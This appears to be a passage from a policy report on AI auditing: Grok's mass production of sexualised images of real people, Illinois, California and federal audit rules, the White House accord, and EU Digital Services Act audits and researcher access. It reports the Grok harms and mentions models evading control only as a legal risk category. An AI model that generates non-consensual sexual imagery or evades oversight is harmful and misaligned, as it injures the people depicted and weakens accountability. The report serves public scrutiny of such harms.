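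The effect of the counts is harder to judge. Grok produced 4.4 million images in the nine days after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. Victims protested publicly. AI Forensics published its count on 5 January, and two days later Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let people use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing.

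The well-known estimate of three million appeared in the Times only on 22 January, after X had imposed its restrictions and Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigating whether the images broke their laws. It can't have caused any of those actions. The earlier counts may have helped, but X had a stronger reason to act. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that several countries demanded internal data and threatened to suspend X and Grok.

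In a follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own app and website still produced much more explicit pictures, including full nudity. Those images are private unless someone shares them, so a count of public posts could show great progress even if some of the abuse had moved to the app and website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* suggests that the problem persisted in public too.

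AI Forensics reported suspected images of minors to French regulators and sent recommendations to the European Commission and EU legislators. In July the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the Commission announced that the ban had taken effect on 2 December 2026.

Advocates probably contributed to this law, since they gave legislators figures and proposals. But the ban also followed months of public anger, official investigations in several countries, and a lawsuit against xAI by Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and was the subject of explicit deepfakes. Grok was also not the only reason for a ban. Writing for AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argued that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X went well beyond Grok, and added that X had blocked the group's research into them. The order of events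 can't show how much each factor mattered.

The affair also shows why campaigns tend to favour vivid harms. The images were shocking and public, and a computer could sort them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that other harms, such as the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves, are difficult to measure or to trace to one company. Grok still deserved attention, but even a serious harm may never produce a figure like three million if it happens gradually in private conversations.

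### Working on bills

Advocates can also try to change what companies must disclose. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the group's work on several state laws passed in 2026. Illinois now requires annual audits of frontier developers. California is creating standards for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. The Coalition says its staff commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

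Funders also took part directly. In June, Deb (2026) wrote on behalf of Omidyar Network, which makes grants and investments, to the legislator who introduced California's auditor-registration bill. Deb supported that bill and its companion on standards, calling the approach "flexible, market-based and future-oriented". The letter predates the attack on Hugging Face, so it supports the Coalition's claim that the states were already working on audits before the attack made them look urgent.

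None of this shows how much influence either organisation had. The Coalition doesn't say which of its suggestions legislators adopted, and a letter of support may not change any votes. Comparing drafts of the bills from before and after the Coalition commented would be a better test.

Donors' agendas deserve more attention when a group argues for a market in auditing than when it publishes a count of images, because other people can repeat a count but can't check a policy preference in the same way. Laws that require or license audits also create business for auditors. Omidyar Network signed its own letter, so legislators knew whose view they were reading, but it didn't state in the letter whether it has money in any auditing firm. It would be reasonable to ask any funder whose grantees testify for such a bill whether it has money in one.

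Advocates also disagree about what audits can do. The Transparency Coalition wants auditors to verify that developers follow the law and their own safety protocols. Gallagher, who thinks such compliance audits achieve little when the rules are weak, prefers a system closer to financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. California's plan, as Deb describes it, partly resembles this model. The state would set outcomes such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieve them, but participation would be voluntary for developers.

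## Which US laws and pledges call for audits, and who receives the reports?

Illinois is the only US state that will require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and the requirement starts in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors sooner, but they face no penalty if they don't. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to use one. New York City's audit law covers hiring tools, not frontier models. The measures also differ in who receives the auditor's report.

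| Measure | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Key date | What the auditor checks | Who must receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | 1 January 2028 | Compliance with the Act's main section, including the developer's own framework | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general, all in redacted form |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | In force or enacted | Not applicable | Not applicable |
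| California SB 813 | No | Criteria for recognising auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Risks from an AI system | Nobody in particular |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Controls a company needs in order to comply with state law | The auditee |
| White House accord | Six companies have pledged to | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company's safety controls work | A committee of the company's board |

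### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this audit requirement to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that later crosses these thresholds has 90 days to comply. A well-funded start-up with revenue below the threshold could train an equally powerful model without needing an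 auditor, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model.

The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. It also bars misleading statements about such risks. The auditor apparently doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because these are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the Act's wording.

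"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold too. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes wrong answers about voting and sexualised images of real people, two of the harms that uninvited auditors have measured best.

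Within these limits, the developer largely writes the rules for its own audit. Its framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as deciding whether a model could be dangerous and protecting model weights from theft. The Act doesn't set the level of danger at which a developer must respond or the safeguards it must use, so a developer with a lax framework could pass its audit easily.

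The Act does give a determined auditor some room for criticism, though. The report must include "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for them enough power. An auditor could therefore criticise a safety team that follows every rule but can't delay a launch. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only in-house.

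The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety.

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention testing models or interviewing employees, so an auditor may have to negotiate for both. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that questioning staff can reveal errors that documents don't.

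### One report, from signature to attorney general

Suppose an auditor spends the spring of 2028 at a developer and finds that the developer released a model two weeks before its safety team finished a hacking test. The developer's framework requires that test before release. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer receives it on 1 June.

The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe the late test, explain why it happened and recommend improvements. The full version also shows who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they examined.

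At this point the auditor has no duty to send the report to anyone else, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. The developer has until 1 July to post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it redacts the name of a test and the model's score, for example, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

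By the same date, the developer must send the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the attorney general. These officials therefore get the same text that the public can read online. The Act also lets them request access to the report, but again "with redactions".

The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to hold unredacted audit reports sometimes, because it exempted them from freedom-of-information requests, along with any auditors' notes and working papers that reach the state. But the Act sets out no procedure for getting these documents. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in an investigation or lawsuit, and the developer has to keep it for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years. However, the attorney general would have to decide whether to investigate after reading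 only the redacted version.

The Illinois Act's weakest point seems to be that it allows redacted passages to be withheld from the attorney general as well as the public. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep some passages off a website, but a much weaker reason to keep them from the attorney general, who could hold them in confidence under an exemption already in the Act. The auditor, who has seen everything, has no role in checking the redactions. METR can tell the public when Anthropic's redactions affect METR's conclusions. The Act doesn't guarantee auditors that right, so a careful auditor would write it into the contract.

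In the example, the published report would probably still show that the test was late. The attorney general could then sue the developer for breaking its own framework and ask for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if the developer had violated the Act before. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but next year's auditor could notice if it ignored them.

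The same maximum penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It is also roughly the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderately thorough audit, so a first fine might cost no more than obeying the law. Most companies will probably comply anyway, since the publicity from refusing an audit would be worse than the fine.

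The Act has no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30-day period for publication begins only when the report arrives. The duty under Illinois law to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have little history to examine. Informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. The state's first annual AI safety report, due by 1 January 2029, must summarise serious incidents but need not discuss the audits.

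Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This could make companies safer sooner. But the duty to publish wouldn't cover a trial audit, so the public might never learn what problems a developer found or whether it fixed them.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California and New York regulate much the same companies, and, as Levi and colleagues point out, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires frameworks as well as transparency reports that cover third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably just disclose that.

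The California and New York laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as Illinois, except that New York also requires a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 100 people instead of 50. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists the New York bill as due for amendment under an agreement with the governor, so early copies of the bill are unreliable.

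Without an audit, checking whether a company follows its framework is left to the state and to watchdogs such as the Midas Project, who mostly have to rely on published documents. An auditor with the access that Illinois law provides could have found out whether OpenAI had privately assigned the risk tiers that Midas found missing from the company's system cards.

### California's two laws about auditors

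California's newer laws instead address the problem that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1405, on registering auditors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June they announced they were amending the bills to work together. Both became law on 9 September 2026.

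Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply for recognition as an independent verification organization (IVO) and what would disqualify it. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take market-rate fees from those companies as long as the fees don't depend on the results. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

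Sen. Jerry McNerney's law creates a way to recognise AI evaluators, but it expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office, is therefore generous in describing the law as establishing independent evaluations of AI. A developer might still hire an evaluator to reassure customers, or because a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit done to the recognised standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

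IVOs will send the agency and the legislature annual reports on their testing methods, changes in funding that affect their independence, and changes to the information in their applications. The reports will not necessarily include what the IVOs found in the AI systems they tested.

Descriptions of SB 813 from before September may not match the enacted law. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a new state commission on AI standards and treats an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a kind of audit. The enacted law has neither. It leaves the choice of standards mostly to the agency and its working groups, and doesn't list the outcomes that Omidyar Network's letter described in June.

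AB 1405 is stricter, though it applies to auditors, not developers. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the same agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that a developer hires to check its compliance with SB 53 would therefore almost certainly have to register. An evaluator who tests whether a model can build a weapon probably wouldn't, unless the test was part of a compliance check.

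Legislators probably wrote the ban with professional auditors in mind, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone working on behalf of a third party, and most of its rules are written for audits in which the audited party cooperates. But the ban's wording could still raise doubts for a watchdog like Midas, which also examines whether companies comply with state law.

To register, an auditor must describe its services, procedures and standards, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It must list any certifications but doesn't have to pass an exam, so the registry is closer to a directory with rules of conduct than to a licence. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

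Some of the conduct rules are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess a system they helped design, and anyone who worked for the auditee on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

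AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This requirement is valuable, and the Illinois Act states it less clearly. But under AB 1405 the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and neither has to publish it or send it to the state, so a company that withheld evidence may be the only one to receive the auditor's account of what was missing.

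Virginia has gone less far, since the licensing study that its HB 797 orders doesn't oblige any company to accept an audit.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should set up four layers of control:

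1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external auditors and oversees repairs.

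Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or give them to the government. A board can order a company to fix a problem at once, which an Illinois official can't do. The Illinois Act doesn't require the audit report to reach the board, so a company that followed both would have a better system than either provides alone. But if a company followed only the accord, it could receive a damning report and outsiders would have no right to know.

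The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, although the accord's text states that some of the measures might eventually become law. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

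The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026." Each company is also to form its internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by that date. According to Stan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

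By 31 January 2027, the companies should also have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. An auditor could therefore be under contract for a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The committee might also hold its first review before the auditor has any findings, because the companies did not agree on a deadline for finishing an audit.

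The December reports don't name the auditors. But OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that they have already met the deadline through their embedded evaluators.

These arrangements probably do not match the accord's third layer. An auditor under the accord is supposed to assess whether the company's controls work, but METR's first assessment inside Anthropic mainly concerned the pace of AI research. Apollo and Transluce each cover only part of OpenAI's controls. The phrase "monitor model safety" is vague enough to include almost any of this work.

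State law may give the pledge a little force. From 1 January 2027, Illinois can penalize a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could still ignore the pledge without breaking that rule. But if it falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the attorney general would have grounds to act.

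### Federal bills

Congress has passed no audit requirement for frontier developers, and its proposals have changed quickly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the draft would also have created a national audit duty, dramatically expanding the Illinois idea of independent audits.

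Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

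*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, is the least prescriptive of the three. The July summary isn't a safe guide to what the revised bill requires of auditors.
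- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Government evaluators would solve the main problem with reporting in Illinois, because officials could look at the evidence themselves instead of relying on a copy the developer had edited. The public might still see little of that evidence. Brundage and colleagues' objections to leaving most auditing to governments would also apply.

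None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit would probably survive them. The Illinois Act also lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if it imposes equivalent duties, including audits at least as strict, and the state agency designates it. The federal audits would have to cover the reporting of serious incidents, even though the Illinois audit itself seems to leave that out. The White House accord couldn't qualify because it doesn't require anything.

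### Is it too early to require audits?

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They argued that voluntary transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and that audits must be mandatory and independent. They also asked for models to be examined before companies use them internally, and for the government to set the safety standards. Government standards would address the circularity in Illinois, where an auditor mostly checks a company against rules the company wrote.

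The accord supports their argument about voluntary measures. Its signatories chose the terms, and an embarrassed company can leave without paying a fine. But six companies agreed in principle to an outside auditor within weeks of the letter, while the Illinois requirement won't start until 2028. A voluntary scheme can begin sooner than a law, and it may show legislators which kinds of audit are practical.

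Opponents of mandates say AI auditing doesn't yet exist as a profession. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, answered that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

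Ellerveld's comparison leaves out the fact that financial auditors have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, while nobody has an equivalent for what counts as a safe model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is sympathetic to outside assessment but acknowledges that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts agree little about the key risks. The Illinois Act nevertheless requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which so far come from fields such as accounting.

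Bennett's complaint is much stronger against audits that judge whether a model is safe than against compliance audits. Auditors in other industries already have the skills for compliance audits, and they would need technical help but not a new science. Illinois has mostly required compliance audits, so it can start without waiting for that science to develop.

Waiting also has a drawback, because few people will train as auditors if there are no clients, and a legal duty creates them. Illinois has given auditors and developers about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare, and California has allowed over two years before registration becomes compulsory. However, Bennett is right about the order of events. Companies will hire auditors under the accord in December 2026. Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria for recognising a competent auditor are due, and California's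 registry need not open until a year later.

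## How do European rules use auditors, researchers and complaints?

Europe has more experience with compulsory audits than any US state. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year, and the first reports came out in late 2024. The DSA also gives researchers a right to access platforms' data. The newer AI Act regulates AI directly, but it relies much more on companies to check themselves.

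The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They cover AI mainly where it is part of a platform, such as the algorithms that choose what people see, or Grok on X. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, also designated ChatGPT in August 2026. The Commission classed it as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. A newly designated service has four months to comply, so the rules begin to apply to ChatGPT in December 2026.

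### The yearly audit

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform pays for the audit. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, as Google (2025) explains in its response to one audit. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions, whereas an auditor in Illinois may have to negotiate for some of this.

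If an audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform has one month from receiving the report to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it won't, and three months to publish the report and its response. It must also publish its own yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children and elections.

The platform can cut confidential passages from the public versions, so these may differ from what the authorities get, as Tremau's *DSA Database* notes. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full text, with the reasons for each cut. The Illinois Act, by contrast, lets a developer send the attorney general a redacted report.

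### What the auditors found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG carries out some of them itself, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
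| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of opinions on individual duties that were negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-round reports as adverse or qualified, probably because it includes the two reports that gave no overall opinion. Two more platforms, Temu and XNXX, should have published audits in 2025 but had not by December.

Platforms look worse in the overall opinions than in the detailed ones because each platform has dozens of duties, and failing one is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. In 2025, platforms most often failed to tell people who had reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how they could contest it, with 43% of opinions on that duty negative. On the much broader duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5% of opinions were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and auditors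 reached no conclusion in 18%.

Auditors can count late letters to users, but there is no agreed standard for an adequate assessment of a risk to elections, so audit results don't show that platforms handle systemic risks better than they handle those letters. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, without considering whether a particular launch should have had an assessment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law.

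A platform can document its risk assessment process more carefully and still reach the same shallow conclusions. KPMG found that platforms' procedures had matured by the second round, but *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European advocacy organisations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in how platforms understood and addressed risks to elections and public debate. Compliance audits in Illinois could easily produce a similar result.

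### X changes its auditor

Auditors also tend to say less about platforms that the Commission is investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that they should often withhold an opinion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risks for this reason. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

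The first argument has some merit, but it is a better reason for giving a narrower opinion than for giving none. An auditor could report what it found, say what evidence it lacked, and leave the legal conclusion to the Commission.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm affected those risks. X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation.

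According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any single duty in the second round, although its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. So a small part of the improvement between the two rounds may reflect a change of auditor. The DSA allows such changes, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence, but a platform can also replace a critical auditor before the problems that auditor found are resolved. Whether being paid by the platform makes auditors more lenient is a separate question.

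The third round of risk reports is now appearing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now include it in their assessments of many kinds of harm. Google has added risks such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but discusses this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, which is strange given that Grok produced millions of sexualised images. The Commission is investigating X over Grok, so X's auditor will give no opinion on the matter if it follows the 2025 practice.

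FTI now audits Pornhub, and for the second year running it found the site non-compliant on protecting minors. It rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. An auditor can evidently criticise the platform that pays it, but Pornhub still hasn't introduced the checks across its site.

### How a researcher gets data

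Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data for studying systemic risks in the EU. For data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, they apply to the company. For data that only the company holds, such as records of what its algorithm recommended, they need a regulator's approval. The second route opened on 28 October 2025 and works as follows:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guidance, requires this first.
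2. The researcher decides what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers may also request data that a catalogue leaves out.
3. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need this data and promise to publish the results free of charge.
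4. The regulator where the platform is based makes the decision. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A dispute may go to mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that a platform in Ireland may also appeal against the request itself.
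6. The platform gives the researcher access on agreed terms. The regulator can withdraw access if the researcher breaks them.

Few researchers have made much progress in getting data from platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had received any data yet (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, and she described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial (summarised in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

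DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The team heard from the Irish regulator on 19 February, about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven points, including security and independence from commercial interests. Two members of the team had previously taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience is unlikely to fully explain the failure.

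Researchers' access to platform data depends heavily on one office, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which supervised 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A study that compares several platforms also needs a separate application for each. The first applications will be slow, as under any new system, and regulators have good reason to be careful with people's private data.

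The route has limits that faster decisions won't remove. Newsrooms and campaign groups can use it only through a research organisation. It also covers only designated services, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on DSA data access for researchers* (2025), so a researcher can't use it to get records from an AI developer that has no designated service. ChatGPT's designation is therefore potentially important, because a vetted researcher could now try to find out, for example, how often people ask it about voting.

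Results for public data vary between companies. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

### The decision against X

In the 2025 audits, no platform got a negative opinion on researchers' access to data. On 5 December that year, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. It was the first decision to find a company in breach of the DSA. The other two breaches were a misleading blue checkmark, which users could buy, and an inadequate public archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

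The Commission attributed €40 million of X's fine to the data access problems. A committee of the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its contents. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. It later had three employees working on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

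The Commission also found that X had refused researchers on unlawful grounds. X turned away researchers outside the EU, although the law requires only that their research help people understand risks in the EU. It demanded an institutional affiliation, which is necessary only for non-public data. X steered rejected applicants towards its paid service, and the Commission concluded that charging for access unlawfully restricted research. The Commission also found that X could not ban qualified researchers from "scraping", or collecting public posts automatically without the company's own interface. It rejected only one of the complaints it considered, which was about how long access lasted.

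Marsh and Seiling welcome the decision, and both had a stake in it. X had blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, where Marsh works. But the facts they describe come largely from X's internal documents and from the Commission's exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. Outsiders' evidence reached an authority much more clearly here than in most AI cases. A refused application is itself useful evidence if the researcher keeps the correspondence.

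X had 90 working days to present a plan for fixing its researcher access and advertising archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. A company can challenge such a decision in the EU's General Court, but doing so doesn't by itself suspend the duty to comply. Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to start rejecting researchers on other grounds, such as weak data protection, and note that researchers still have no clear way to contest a refusal.

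The case took two years from the opening of formal proceedings. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, opened 15 investigations and concluded three of them. It accepted binding promises in two and imposed a fine in the third. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

Users, or an organisation acting for them, can also complain to the regulator in their own country, which passes the complaint to the platform's home regulator if necessary. X went to court in Ireland over how the country's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles complaints, arguing that it was exceeding its powers. X lost in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

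### Which AI systems need an outside assessor?

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare. Before selling one, a company must show that the system meets standards for things such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In most cases the company makes this assessment itself. When the Act requires an outside assessor, it is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products.

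An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The table gives the new dates.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The company, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, exams, credit, welfare and policing | The company | 2 December 2027 |
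| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Generally whoever assesses the product, which for riskier products is a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| The most capable general-purpose models | The company, with outside evaluators if it follows the Code of Practice | Since 2 August 2025 |

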